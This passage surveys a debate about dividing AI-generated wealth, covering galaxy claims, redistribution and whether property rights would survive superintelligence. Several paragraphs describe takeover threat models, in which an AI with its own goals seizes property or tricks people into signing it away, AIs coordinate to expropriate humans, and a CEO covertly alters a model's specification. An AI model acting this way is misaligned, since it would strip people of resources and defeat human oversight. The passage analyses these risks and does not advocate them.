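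The essay proposes making the claims impossible to sell, as Social Security benefits already are by law. It compares the epilogue's plan to Russia's privatization after the fall of the Soviet Union, when citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few people in control. The essay also proposes distributing only the nearest resources at first and leaving the rest for later rounds. A commenter replied that people could win those rounds by making copies of themselves, and the essay's author suggested counting all the copies as one person.

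The rich may not be able to buy most of the claims. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI 2040* calculated that each person would receive about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Suppose the richest 1% own half of everything on Earth and offer all of it for everyone else's claims. Each seller would get about half the world's average wealth per person. Someone with almost nothing might accept, as many Russians did, but someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year could afford to refuse. So if the dividend comes well before the claims, most people may keep their galaxies without any ban on selling.

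The essay's author expects large-scale redistribution to remain politically impossible, so both proposals avoid it. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people now defend inequality because they see it as a reward for work and talent, and because many hope to be rich one day, but that neither reason would make sense once AI did all the work. This is a fair reply to the evidence from *The Great Leveler*, since none of the societies the book covers had lost those reasons. But voters who changed their minds would have to vote for redistribution while their votes still had influence.

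### Whether property would survive

All these proposals assume that someone will enforce claims to property. *On Owning Galaxies* (Lermen, 2026) argues that nobody would. Property rights have always rested on force, and people with great wealth and little power tend to lose the wealth, as the Aztecs lost their gold to Spain. A superintelligent AI with its own goals could take everything, or trick people into signing it away. Several such AIs might respect one another's property, but they would have no need to extend this to humans. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

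In the comments, Alexander agreed that an AI with the wrong goals would leave people with nothing. But developers currently train their models to follow written specifications that require them to serve users well and obey the law. Alexander thinks that if this training succeeds, the existing system of government and property could survive, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. A chief executive who wanted to seize control would need to change the specification without any colleague noticing or objecting. Other commenters found this too trusting, and suggested that employees might go along with their leader, or that the whole company might act against the rest of the world.

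Giving AIs property rights might protect everyone else's property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs with something to lose would be less likely to rebel, because if they made expropriation normal, they might be expropriated next. The blog post *Dos Capital* argues that AIs would find it hard to do business without property rights, but would end up with all the capital if they had those rights, even if they never stole anything. They might then eventually coordinate to take what people had left.

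Distance is another difficulty. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes how an owner in one star system could cheat a trading partner in another for a very long time before word spread. Its remedy is to send a superintelligent monitor with every colonizing probe.

If Lermen is right, the elite that decides whether to share will be whoever controls the most capable AI, and shareholders may have no say. A founder's pledge to give away shares would mean nothing if the shares became worthless. Control of AI would then be more urgent than any plan for dividing its profits. In the reply to Laine, Alexander suggests that governments check what AI companies' specifications tell a model to do when the company and the government disagree. A polite letter from the White House might be enough to change those instructions now, while the companies still have to listen.
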